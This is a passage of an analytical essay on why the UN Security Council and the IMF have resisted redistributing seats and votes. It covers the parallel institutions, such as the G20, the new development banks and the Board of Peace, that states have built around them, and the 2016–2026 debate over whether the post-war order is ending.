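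A demand for consensus sets a much higher bar than the Charter's two-thirds rule, because it lets any determined group of states stop the talks from producing a draft. In October China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also opposed negotiating from a text, setting deadlines or settling the five subjects one at a time, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). He said Africa deserved priority and reform should aim to correct the over-representation of developed countries. Russia similarly opposes more seats for Western states but supports seats for Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Sputnik's *俄外交部：联合国安理会改革问题将于12月谈判中讨论* (2026). The G4 countries campaign jointly, so India and Brazil are tied to Germany and Japan, which Russia or China is likely to reject.

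African leaders made the strongest case for change at the Assembly in September 2026. Kenya's president, William Ruto, complained that "five nations possess a permanent power that the other 188 do not". Prokerala's *World leaders demand UN Security Council reform* reports that Sierra Leone, which speaks for the African Union on reform, asked for five elected seats and at least two permanent seats, with a veto for as long as the veto exists. Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 members, or 28%, and already holds three of the ten elected seats. It therefore has a much stronger complaint about permanent membership than about the number of seats.

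In 2024 the United States offered to support two permanent African seats without a veto. India has now rejected that kind of seat for itself as well. *UNSC permanent seats without veto are second-class* (Singh, 2026) reports that Harish said in October 2026 that permanent members without a veto would be "second-class". This is a harder line than the G4 draft of 2005, which would have put off the question of a veto for 15 years. Harish also argued that the enlargement of 1965 strengthened the permanent five by changing the ratio of permanent to elected members from 5:6 to 5:10. He was only half right, because one veto can now override fourteen other members instead of ten, but the permanent five's share of the votes fell from 45% to 33%.

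Harish rejected longer renewable terms too, because "periodic elections and the concept of permanency are fundamentally contradictory". League of Nations members made a similar offer in 1926, when Brazil and Spain demanded permanent seats on the League's Council. They offered the two countries "semi-permanent" seats, which each could keep as long as the Assembly re-elected it. Both refused, as Lipscy recalls in *Renegotiating the World Order*, though Spain later changed its mind.

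The demand for a veto is understandable, but it makes agreement less likely because existing permanent members would have to share their most valuable right, and states that already think the Council is paralysed would have to accept more governments that could block its decisions. India, which has served eight two-year terms since 1950, is competing with Tajikistan for a non-permanent seat in 2028–29.

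At the end of October, the Russian diplomat Anna Evstigneeva told RIA Novosti that no model of reform yet had the support of most members. Russia expected the next round of talks to begin in December.

### IMF quotas since 2006

IMF members started with small changes. In 2006 they raised the quotas of China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey, which were far out of line with their economies. In 2008 they agreed on further increases, tripled members' basic votes and fixed these at about 5.5% of the total, so that growing quotas would no longer dilute them. They also adopted the quota formula that is still in use:

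Calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is the country's share of the world total, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. GDP is weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Openness is the sum of a country's payments to and receipts from abroad, and variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The power of 0.95 slightly favours small members, so a country whose total is 20 times another's has a calculated quota only about 17 times as large.

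Including PPP had been "a longstanding wish of developing countries", according to the IMF. But openness favours Europe, because trade between Germany and France counts as international while trade between Chinese provinces does not. The formula is also only a guide, and members negotiate the actual quotas.

The largest change resulted from the financial crisis, when the Fund needed money. Finance ministers from the G20, a group of leading economies, agreed on it in South Korea in October 2010, according to the IMF's *Questions and Answers*. Total quotas would double, and China's share of the votes would rise from 3.8% to about 6.1%. The American share would fall by only a fraction of a percentage point, so the United States would easily keep its veto.

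The package included an amendment on the composition of the executive board, and the new quotas could not take effect without it. Most members accepted it within a few years. The US Congress did not approve it until December 2015, although the Obama administration had negotiated the deal and the larger American quota would mostly replace money the country had already promised to lend. Some Republicans disliked the Fund's loans to Europe, and others wanted concessions on unrelated matters. By 21 January 2016, 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted the amendment, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*. Without the United States, those members would have held about 77%.

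In this case the veto protected nothing important to the United States. The rule gave the country a blocking share, and its constitution left the decision to Congress, which was occupied with other matters.

In December 2023 IMF members agreed to raise every quota by 50%, which would leave each member's share unchanged. This allowed governments that wanted a bigger Fund to agree with those, like the United States, that did not want to give China more votes. The increase still needs the consent of members with 85% of the quotas, according to the IMF (2025). By October 2024 only 42 members, with 36.65%, had consented.

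In May 2026 the IMF's executive board again extended the deadline for members to consent to the quota increase, this time to 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). President Trump had asked Congress to approve the increase in his budget request for 2026 (Bretton Woods Committee, *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still seeking that approval in mid-October 2026 (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). By then the increase had been pending for almost three years, although it would not shift even one percentage point of voting power.

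Members have postponed the harder question of shares to the next review. In April 2026 they agreed on the Diriyah Guiding Principles (IMF 2026). Under these principles, shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but without "excessive change" for any one member in a single review. Members have agreed to work on a new formula, though they still disagree about whether the present one is satisfactory. In *Statement*, Saudi Arabia's central bank governor, Al-Sayari, called the principles a historic milestone after "nearly two decades of impasse". That description seems generous, since the principles contain no numbers.

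Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expect the review to finish in 2028 and think members will see it as illegitimate if large economies such as China and India gain no votes. Bessent says he would accept a realignment that reflects members' place in the world economy, but he also says the Fund already has enough resources. That view could stand in the way of a realignment, because shares normally change only when total quotas grow.

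### How large is the gap?

Dividing a member's share of IMF votes by its share of world output, as Lipscy does, gives a simple measure of the gap between them. A result of 1 means the two shares match. The output shares below are rounded estimates for 2025.

| | IMF votes | World output, market rates | Votes ÷ output | World output, PPP | Votes ÷ output (PPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 26.1% | 0.6 | 14.8% | 1.1 |
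| China | 6.1% | 16.6% | 0.4 | 19.6% | 0.3 |
| India | 2.6% | 3.5% | 0.8 | 8.4% | 0.3 |
| Japan | 6.1% | 3.7% | 1.7 | 3.3% | 1.9 |
| Germany | 5.3% | 4.3% | 1.2 | 3.0% | 1.8 |
| United Kingdom | 4.0% | 3.4% | 1.2 | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| France | 4.0% | 2.9% | 1.4 | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Italy | 3.0% | 2.2% | 1.4 | 1.8% | 1.7 |

Estimates of China's share of world output vary by about a point (the Congressional Research Service gave 17.7% for 2024), but China is underrepresented by any of them. Whether India is underrepresented depends heavily on the measure. The United States has fewer votes than its output at market rates would justify, so its privilege comes from the 85% threshold, not the size of its voting share.

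The four European countries in the table together have 2.7 times as many votes as China, though their combined output is smaller. They and Japan would lose the most from a realignment that preserved the American veto. The four have more than 15% of the votes, enough to block a realignment.

A realignment that gave the United States no new quota would soon threaten its veto. The country has 17.42% of quotas, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (2026). Quotas account for about 94.5% of all votes, and US basic votes add 0.03 percentage points, so the US share of votes is 0.945 × 17.42 + 0.03, or 16.49%. If only other members' quotas grew, total quotas could rise by just under 10% before the US share of votes fell to 15% and the country lost its veto. If China received the whole increase, its quota share would rise from 6.4% to a little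 under 15%, still less than its share of world output.

Lipscy used this ratio to show a "World War II effect". For decades the Allied members of the G7 had more votes relative to their output than Germany, Italy and Japan did. The table shows that this effect has gone. In the mid-1990s Japan produced nearly 18% of world output and had less than 6% of the votes, a ratio close to China's today. It now has a large surplus of votes, but mainly because its share of world output collapsed. Members that resist giving a rising economy more votes may find that its shortfall disappears anyway if its growth stalls.

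No single number works as well for the Security Council. Lipscy uses the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's share of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. By this measure Japan has outranked Britain and France since roughly the 1970s, and has been about level with Russia since the Soviet Union broke up. But the index leaves out nuclear weapons and gives steel the same weight as military budgets.

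Other measures rank the countries less clearly. Germany, Japan and India each have a larger economy than Britain, France or Russia at market rates, though India is barely ahead of Britain. Germany and India spent more on their armed forces in 2024 than Britain or France, and Japan spent less. Permanent seats used to be badly mismatched with contributions to the UN's regular budget. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about 20%, while China paid 3.2% and Russia 1.6%. China alone now pays about 20%.

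The Security Council's five permanent members still include the two strongest states by almost any measure. The mismatch between seats and power is in the other three seats, and India has the best claim to one because it ranks high in population, output and military strength. The gap in rights is also much wider than at the IMF, where China has about a third of the votes its economy would justify. In most years India has no vote in the Council.

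### Lipscy's theory of outside options

The political scientist Phillip Lipscy has the best-known explanation of why some institutions adapt to rising powers and others do not. He compares institutions to firms in a market. In a policy area with plenty of competition, a dissatisfied member can credibly threaten to leave, which gives the other members a reason to meet its demands. It cannot make that threat where there is little competition. According to APARC's *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, he expects institutions in competitive areas to adjust or collapse, while the rest can resist change and stay relevant.

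Lipscy's main test compares the IMF and the World Bank. In *Explaining Institutional Change*, he argues that they make a good comparison because they have identical membership and internal rules. Many kinds of donors, including individual governments and private charities, can give development aid, but crisis lending suits a single worldwide institution because it requires information about every country's finances, large sums at short notice, and political cover for imposing unpopular conditions. Lipscy therefore predicts that the World Bank will redistribute influence faster than the IMF.

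Japan's campaign in the 1980s fits the prediction. By then it had the world's second-largest economy, and it threatened to withhold money from the World Bank and the IMF unless it got more votes, more Japanese staff and more respect for its ideas about development. It became the Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but did not reach second place in the IMF until the 1990s.

The two institutions had nearly identical rules, but an increase in the Bank's capital needs three-quarters of the votes, while a change in IMF quotas needs 85%. In the 1980s the United States had about a fifth of the votes in each, so it alone could block a change in IMF quotas but not a capital increase at the Bank. The voting thresholds may therefore explain some of the difference that Lipscy attributes to outside options.

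China's experience is a bigger problem for the theory. China has far more ways to finance development abroad than Japan ever did, so the Bank should have adapted to it well before the Fund. Yet it has about 6% of the votes in both. Nordquist and Christoph expected shares at both to stay the same until about 2030, largely because the United States and Japan were reluctant to give China a bigger role. Japan was an American ally when it made its demands. Members may be more willing to accommodate a dissatisfied ally than a rival, whatever options the rival has outside the institution.

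Credible threats to leave do not always work. The United States announced in 1984 that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, where it paid the largest share of the budget but was often outvoted. It then left, expecting this to speed up reform. UNESCO did not collapse, but by Lipscy's own account it did not seriously reform until 1999.

States have many alternatives to the Security Council when they want to use force or protect themselves, from alliances to acting alone, which suggests that the Council should have adapted quickly. A defender of the theory could answer that only the Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, so it has no competitors for that service. Both descriptions are fair, so the theory is difficult to test on this case.

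### Why votes moved a little and seats not at all

Lipscy's idea seems most useful when narrowed to the claim that dissatisfied members gain influence when the favoured members need something from them. The IMF needed money after the financial crisis, and a larger quota for China brought in Chinese money. Japan's threat to withhold contributions worked the same way. India can make no comparable threat at the Security Council, which can adopt a resolution without India's money or vote. India could leave the UN, but leaving would harm India more than the permanent five.

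Votes are also easier to trade than seats. IMF members can move half a percentage point of voting power from Belgium to Brazil without excluding or humiliating anyone. A permanent seat on the Security Council cannot be divided, so giving one to a region means choosing one country over its neighbours. This is why the Uniting for Consensus group formed to oppose new permanent seats, and why no equivalent has formed at the IMF, where Italy has its own quota even if it may resent Germany's larger one.

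The IMF's Articles also require a general review of quotas at least every five years. Several reviews have ended without any change, but governments that want more votes don't first have to persuade two-thirds of the membership to discuss the subject.

The amendment rules explain less of the failure to add permanent seats than they appear to. The permanent five have never had to refuse such a seat, because the Assembly has never approved one. In 1965 all five ratified an enlargement that only China among them had voted for. China would very probably refuse to ratify a permanent seat for Japan, but it is unknown what the five would do about a plan for African seats that had won 129 votes. Their power to refuse still affects the negotiations, because Italy and Pakistan lose little by obstructing a plan that other governments already doubt could take effect.

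## Institutions built around the post-1945 bodies, 1974–2026

Governments that could not get more seats or votes in the old institutions have often set up new bodies to do similar work. States that the old institutions favoured have done this too, when the rules or other members blocked them. By 2026 the IMF, the World Bank, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Security Council all shared their fields with newer bodies that worked by different rules.

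### Why build another institution?

The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call this "contested multilateralism". In their 2014 paper of that name, they define it as the use of one multilateral institution to challenge the rules, practices or mission of another. Uniting for Peace would not qualify, because the Security Council and the General Assembly belong to the same organisation.

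Challengers can move an issue to another existing forum. In the 1980s, American companies wanted stronger patent protection abroad, but developing countries resisted in the World Intellectual Property Organization, where every country has one vote. Rich countries then took the subject to the world trade talks, where a government that refused the new patent rules would also lose the tariff cuts. The talks produced an agreement in 1994 that included the patent rules.

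Challengers can also create a new forum. Germany thought the International Energy Agency, founded in 1974 after the first oil shock, focused too much on fossil fuels. In 2009 it led the founding of a separate agency for renewable energy, despite American resistance. Within four years the United States and nearly all the older agency's other members had signed up.

Morse and Keohane also explain when a challenge is likely. If dissatisfied states have no outside option, the old institution stays as it is. If they have one, the institution should normally give way, since it would otherwise lose authority. A new body becomes likely when the other members don't believe the threat to use that option, or when they believe it but a member that can block reform refuses. The last case fits the IMF well, since the United States has a veto there.

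Powerful states can be blocked too. In 2002 Spanish and American officials boarded a North Korean ship and found missiles, but had to release the ship because they had no right under the law of the sea to seize its cargo. The United States then recruited ten other countries to a scheme for intercepting such shipments, and more than 100 had joined by 2012. The scheme has no formal structure, and China did not join.

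### The G7 and the G20

The G7 grew out of a 1975 summit of Western market democracies at Rambouillet, France. *New Multilateralism* (2021) treats the G7 as an early example of the informal groupings that have since multiplied. IMF members were then deadlocked over floating exchange rates. France and the United States settled their differences around the time of the summit, and their compromise became the basis of the exchange-rate rules in the 1978 amendment to the IMF's Articles of Agreement.

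The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, when the G7's finance ministers invited their counterparts from large emerging economies to join them. Its leaders first met in November 2008. In April 2009 they promised to triple the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion. In 2010 the finance ministers agreed on the IMF quota deal that Congress held up for five years. India could negotiate in the G20 on the same footing as the United States, which it could not do in the IMF or the Security Council.

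Neither group has a charter or formal votes, so neither has an amendment rule to satisfy. The G20 admitted the African Union in 2023 by agreement among its members. But informality also leaves members unprotected against exclusion. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025. President Trump then said he would not invite South Africa to the next summit, which the United States was to host, and South Africa had no rule to appeal to.

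### The new development banks

China and its partners went further and founded banks with their own capital and votes. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) is based in Beijing. The New Development Bank, in Shanghai, belongs mainly to its founders: Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

| | World Bank | AIIB | New Development Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 1946 | 2016 | 2015 |
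| Largest voter | United States, 16.05% in the main lending arm | China, 26.4% | Five founders with equal shares |
| Majority for the most important decisions | 85% of votes and three-fifths of members, to amend the articles | Three-quarters of votes and two-thirds of members | Two-thirds of votes and four of the five founders |
| Who can block them | The United States alone | China alone | Any two founders |
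| Approximate lending approved | $69 billion in the year to June 2024, by the two main arms | $8 billion in 2024 | $40 billion in its first ten years |

China's veto in the AIIB works like the American one at the IMF. It would disappear if China's voting share fell to 25%. A Chinese deputy finance minister suggested in 2015 that new members might dilute it, but they haven't so far.

The New Development Bank's five founders gave themselves equal votes, presumably because India would not have joined a second bank that China controlled. Although they had complained for years about founders' privileges, they also guaranteed themselves at least 55% of the combined vote, however many countries join.

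Neither the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) nor the New Development Bank has behaved much like a rival to the World Bank. Britain joined the AIIB in 2015 against American wishes, and Germany, France and Italy followed. Most of the AIIB's first projects were joint loans with the World Bank or other established lenders. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both new banks stopped new business with Russia, although Russia was a founder of the New Development Bank and a leading shareholder in the AIIB. Both banks borrow on international markets and probably feared for their credit ratings. They still lend far less than the World Bank.

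### Swap lines and regional funds

In a swap line, two central banks exchange currencies and agree to reverse the exchange later at the same rate, with the borrower paying interest. During the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve's swap lines peaked at about $580 billion outstanding in December 2008, more than twice what the IMF could lend before the G20 promised to triple its resources. South Korea, where the IMF's 1997 conditions were still resented, got a $30 billion line and did not have to borrow from the IMF again.

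The Federal Reserve alone decides who gets dollars through its swap lines. Since 2013 it has kept permanent lines with only five other central banks, all in rich economies. The United States therefore has a veto in the IMF, the official crisis lender, and complete control of a faster one. China has built its own network of swap lines with more than thirty central banks.

Countries without a dependable swap line have tried regional funds. Japan proposed an Asian monetary fund in 1997 but dropped the idea after the United States and the IMF opposed it. The region's governments later built a more modest arrangement, now worth $240 billion on paper. A member can draw only 40% of its allowance unless it has an IMF programme. The founders of the New Development Bank have a $100 billion fund with a similar rule and a 30% limit. Neither fund had made a crisis loan by the end of 2024.

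Lenders want someone to impose conditions on a borrower in trouble. Neighbouring countries find this awkward to do themselves, so they have left it to the IMF, even though several of them resent how its votes are distributed.

### India's nuclear exemption

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven exporting countries then met in London to agree on what they would sell and on what terms, and their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They worked outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because France, a major exporter, had not joined it. Morse and Keohane, crediting the political scientist Joseph Nye, cite the group as a new body that at least some participants meant to strengthen the old one.

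In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspection, with an exemption for the five nuclear-weapon states. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed this condition in 1995. India could not meet it without giving up its weapons.

The United States wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, and pressed the group for an exemption. Several smaller members objected, but the group approved it by consensus in September 2008. India promised to continue its moratorium on testing and to put its civilian sites under inspection. The inspection pledge covered 14 of its 22 reactors and left the other eight available for military use.

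The exemption lets India buy uranium and reactors abroad while keeping its bombs, though it did not change India's legal status. The suppliers only had to agree to relax their own guidelines, whereas getting the same result through the treaty would have taken an amendment, which dozens of governments could have vetoed.

India has had less success in joining the group. It applied in 2016, but China has refused, arguing that members should belong to the treaty. China has also continued to supply reactors to Pakistan, which has no exemption, claiming that an older agreement covers them. Critics of the Indian deal had warned that one exception would make others harder to refuse.

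### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Countries tired of waiting for the nuclear-weapon states to disarm wrote a stricter treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in January 2021. It bans possessing, testing, using or threatening to use the weapons, with no exception for the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to UN News as republished by allAfrica (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed or joined it.

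European governments and campaigners set a precedent in 1997 by negotiating their own ban on landmines after failing to get strict rules through an existing weapons convention. The United States, Russia and China opposed the ban.

The nuclear ban treaty held its first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The parties adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

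The ban treaty's parties had little reason to disagree, because every state that relies on nuclear deterrence had stayed away. The contrast with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's failed conference in May is therefore weaker evidence in the ban treaty's favor than it seems. Still, no state has left the older treaty to join the newer one, and the ban gives governments that resent their inferior status under the older treaty a way to respond without leaving it.

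### Kosovo and force without the Council

In March 1999 NATO, the American-led military alliance, began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces' attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The alliance did not have the Security Council's authorisation, and expected Russia and China to veto any request for it. Two days into the campaign, a Russian draft resolution demanding an end to the bombing failed by 12 votes to 3. An independent commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate.

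Morse and Keohane argue that NATO not only broke a rule but also extended its own mission and challenged the Council's monopoly on approving the use of force, which gave later governments a precedent for bypassing the Council. They mentioned Syria as a possible case, and in 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites without the Council's approval.

But NATO's members needed the Council to end the war. In June 1999 it approved an international force and a UN administration for Kosovo, with only China abstaining. Governing Kosovo after the war was much easier with Russia's cooperation, which NATO had not needed for the bombing.

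### The Board of Peace

On 17 November 2025 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2803, which backed an American plan for Gaza and authorised a Board of Peace to oversee the territory's reconstruction and transitional government. Thirteen members voted in favour, and Russia and China abstained. Moitra (2026) points out in *The Charter of the Board of Peace* that the Council intended an "international transitional body" for Gaza. The Board's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

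The charter that the United States sent to dozens of governments in January 2026 does not mention Gaza. It describes a general peace-building organisation for places "affected or threatened by conflict". The text, which Magid, in *Full text*, published, gives the chair these powers:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| The chair | Donald Trump, by name and with no fixed term; he designates his own successor |
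| Replacing him | Only if he resigns, or if an executive board that he selects unanimously finds him incapacitated |
| Members | He invites them, and can remove them unless two-thirds of the members object |
| Decisions | One vote per member and a simple majority, subject to his approval |
| Amendments | Two-thirds of the members and the chair; all members and the chair for the rules on membership, governance, money, amendment and dissolution |
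| Interpretation | The chair has the final say |
| Duration | The Board dissolves when he chooses, or at the end of any odd-numbered year unless he renews it by 21 November |

This rule entrenches one person's position. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Trump could remain chair after leaving the White House, though a later president could appoint a different American representative.

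Members serve for up to three years, unless they pay more than $1 billion in cash in the first year. A paid seat, which news reports have called permanent, is much less secure than a permanent seat on the Security Council, because the chair can remove a member that has paid or dissolve the whole Board.

By July 2026, 28 of the 62 countries invited to join the Board of Peace had done so, according to JURIST's *A Veto You Can't See* (2026). The Board lists Argentina, Belarus, Egypt, Indonesia and Israel among its members. In June, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told senators that the government would turn the Board from an intergovernmental organisation into a nongovernmental one. The United States had not yet delivered any of the $10 billion it had pledged. *Board Up Donald Trump's Failed Board of Peace* (Hassan, 2026) raises the possibility that the change was meant to avoid oversight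 by Congress.

The Board has achieved little in Gaza so far. Israel agreed at the end of November to admit a pilot deployment of the planned stabilisation force, with troops from Morocco and Uganda, according to Naharnet's *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026). But Hamas still rules most of the population, and the committee of Palestinian technocrats meant to govern Gaza has been unable to enter, according to a New York Times report cited in Xinhua's *Trump meets Gaza "Board of Peace" members amid stalled peace plan* (2026).

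The journalist Ayesha Naz argues in JURIST that the Security Council lent its authority to the Board, a body it did not create, does not staff and cannot review. She is right that the Board's chair answers to nobody. But Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's senior official for Gaza, briefed the Council in public on 30 November, and Russia or China could veto any extension of the mandate.

The Board fits awkwardly into Morse and Keohane's scheme, which excludes bodies that get their authority from the institution they might challenge. In Gaza the Board acts on the Council's behalf, but it would compete with the Council if it used its wider charter to take up other conflicts.

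### Do parallel bodies weaken the old ones or protect them?

On one reading, parallel bodies gradually weaken the old ones, as members take their money and attention elsewhere. This has happened in global health. The World Health Organization (WHO) let an early vaccine programme languish, so donors and the Gates Foundation helped set up a separate alliance in 2000, and the WHO lost much of its authority over vaccines.

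On the opposite reading, a parallel body relieves pressure, because dissatisfied states get part of what they want and have less reason to attack the old rules. The regional funds fit this reading quite well, since their members have left most of the difficult lending to the IMF. So does Argentina's decision in 2023 to use money from its Chinese swap line to repay the Fund.

A challenge can also push the old institution to reform, as Lipscy's theory of outside options would predict. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that a rival body at first makes cooperation less rewarding, but that what the dissatisfied states give up by backing it shows other members how serious they are, which can lead to accommodation. The Security Council's sanctions on suspected terrorists are an example. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU rules that applied them,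 because people on the list had no proper way to contest their listing. The Security Council created an independent reviewer the next year. From 2011 a name she recommended removing came off the list unless the whole sanctions committee agreed to keep it, though the permanent members kept their veto over everything else. By 2013, 26 of the requests she handled had succeeded and three had been refused.

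The evidence from the development banks is harder to interpret. China's share of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm rose from about 4.5% to nearly 6% under a deal agreed in 2018, two years after the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) opened. But members had planned a review of shares before the AIIB opened. China's alternatives to the IMF were also growing, yet its share of IMF votes has not changed since 2016.

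Where countries go when they have a real choice would help show which reading is right. A count of new institutions can't settle that, and both readings allow for the old ones' survival. If governments that could borrow from either the IMF or a regional fund began to choose the regional fund, and then gave less weight to the IMF's advice or withheld money from it, that would be evidence of erosion. If they kept paying into the IMF and stopped pressing for more votes there, that would suggest relief. Comparing their demands before and after they gained an alternative would be more informative than comparing total lending, which mostly follows financial crises.

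On present evidence, the newer institutions seem mostly to have relieved pressure on the economic bodies but eroded the Security Council's control over force. The IMF loses little when another lender helps a country in trouble, and may even get its own loans back sooner. The Council's special authority depends on other bodies not approving wars, so every exception weakens it.

The Board of Peace should provide a test fairly soon. Trump must decide by 21 November 2027 whether to renew it, and its UN mandate expires less than six weeks later. The United States could ask the Security Council for an extension, which would mean bargaining with Russia and China, or it could carry on under the Board's charter alone.

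## Is the post-1945 order ending? The debate of 2016–2026

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies, and the UN's secretary-general warned of "imminent financial collapse". Commentators had been announcing the end of the post-war order since 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Trump first won the presidency. Yet no permanent member has left the UN, and the UN Charter's articles on the veto remain in force.

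Part of the confusion comes from the word "order". The German Marshall Fund's *What is the Liberal International Order?* argues that Western policymakers use the phrase so imprecisely that they end up defending the whole order uncritically. Someone who says the order is ending may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
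|---|---|---|
| American leadership is ending | The United States leaves institutions, stops paying and abandons allies, and later governments do not reverse this | Congress or the next president restores the money and the memberships |
| Liberal norms are weakening | Governments openly reject human rights, democracy and free trade, and pay no price for it | Governments break these norms but still deny or excuse it |
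| The ban on conquest is failing | Other states recognise land taken by force as the conqueror's | Invasions happen, but most states refuse to recognise the gains |
| The formal institutions are dying | Members leave, ignore binding decisions or build a replacement | Members pay late and complain, but keep attending and competing for seats |

American leadership could end without conquest becoming normal, if other states enforced the ban on it. The Security Council could also keep meeting even if conquest became common, much as the League's Council kept meeting while Japan held Manchuria.

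### Ikenberry's case for resilience

G. John Ikenberry, whose *After Victory* explained why a victor might accept limits on its power, became the best-known defender of the view that the order would survive. *The end of liberal international order?* (Ikenberry, 2018) sets out three rival diagnoses. The first is that only American leadership is ending, and a fairly open order will continue under new leadership. The second is that openness depends on Western dominance and will disappear with it. The third is that the modern faith in progress through reason, science and trade is ending.

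Ikenberry favoured the most hopeful of these and called the trouble a crisis of success. During the Cold War, the liberal order covered only the Western half of the world. Its members were similar, mostly trusted one another and shared an enemy. After the Soviet collapse the order spread to many more countries, which disagreed about who should lead and who should pay. Western workers, whose incomes had stagnated, also stopped believing that it protected them. Ikenberry thought liberal states could return to a small group with deep commitments or accept a large one with less demanding rules. He expected some version of the order to last because closed blocs would harm more people than they helped, and because neither China nor Russia had a model that others wanted to copy.

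A second argument from the same year is more useful for judging the UN and the IMF. Deudney and Ikenberry, in *Liberal World*, point out that many post-war institutions are not especially liberal. They call these institutions "Westphalian", after the 1648 peace associated with state sovereignty, because the institutions solve problems for sovereign states of any kind. For example, the Soviet Union worked with the United States through the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox. The UN protects sovereignty and gives great powers special rights, which suits autocracies as well as democracies. If this is right, the veto could easily outlast the liberal norms associated with 1945.

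Their predictions about leaving institutions were less accurate. They expected withdrawal to be "devilishly complicated" and thought any American government would have to sustain its alliances. Britain left the European Union in 2020, and Trump began 66 withdrawals with one memorandum. Under the argument about Westphalian institutions, members need not be democracies, but they must be "status quo powers" that can keep their commitments. Russia, which claims to have annexed five regions of Ukraine, does not meet that condition.

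Ikenberry has become more worried. He told Maben (2026), in *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, that a collapse was now "more likely" because the American government was trying to undermine the order it used to lead. But he still considered institutions "very hard to kill". Leaving NATO would take an act of Congress, and bodies such as the WHO would still be there for a later president to rejoin.

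UNESCO's history supports both his hope and his worry, because governments can reasonably expect the United States to come back but have little reason to expect it to stay. The United States left in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the third U.S. departure to December 2026.

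### Mearsheimer's case that it was bound to fail

John Mearsheimer, the realist who doubted in the 1990s that institutions had much effect of their own, thinks the liberal order "was destined to collapse". His 2019 article *Bound to Fail*, as summarised in the Belfer Center's *International Security Journal Highlights*, argues that a state can try to remake the world in its own image only when no rival is strong enough to threaten it. The United States was in that position only after the Cold War. Before then, in his view, the West was a military bloc whose members happened to be mostly liberal.

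Mearsheimer believes the attempt to spread liberalism then destroyed the conditions it needed. Wars to install democracy met nationalist resistance. Voters in rich countries objected when international bodies took over decisions and when immigration rose, and some lost their jobs because of open trade. Trade also made China rich enough to become a rival, which ended American dominance. He predicted a thin worldwide order for managing the economy and arms control, and beneath it two tighter, competing blocs led by the United States and China.

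He and Ikenberry both trace the crisis to the expansion after the Cold War, but they disagree about whether the smaller Western group of the 1950s was a liberal order. If it was, liberal states have a liberal order to return to when a rival appears, but if it was only an alliance, they can expect little more than another alliance.

Recent events also fit poorly with Mearsheimer's predictions. He expected the United States to tighten its own bloc against China, but in 2026 it was threatening its allies with tariffs and pressing Denmark to give up Greenland. He also expected arms control to be one of the few things rivals would keep, but the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals has expired. The UN's survival is consistent with his view, because even hostile great powers may want somewhere to bargain.

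### Was the order ever liberal or global?

Some historians think both men start from a myth. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *World order*, the planners of 1944–45 designed institutions for the whole world, but by 1949 American leaders had instead improvised a hierarchy of allies and clients in one part of it. When the Soviet Union decided not to join the IMF, the surprised State Department asked its Moscow embassy why. George Kennan's reply, the "Long Telegram", became a founding text of the Cold War. Fear of communism then led Congress to fund aid and alliances it would otherwise have refused.

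The contents of the order also kept changing. Human rights were largely absent from diplomacy for two decades after the war. The IMF initially gave governments room to control their economies but later pressed them to open up. The United States at first sent money to its allies, but from the 1980s it depended on foreign savings to cover its deficits. On this account, there is no original design to restore, and Trump is partly a result of Americans' long-standing reluctance to carry special burdens.

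This describes the alliances and the trading system well. It is less accurate about the written rules, because the UN Charter's amendment article has kept the Security Council's five permanent members in place for 81 years, despite all the improvisation. The critics are right that "the order" was never one thing, so the end of American leadership would not automatically end the parts that other powerful states also want.

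### Carney's "rupture"

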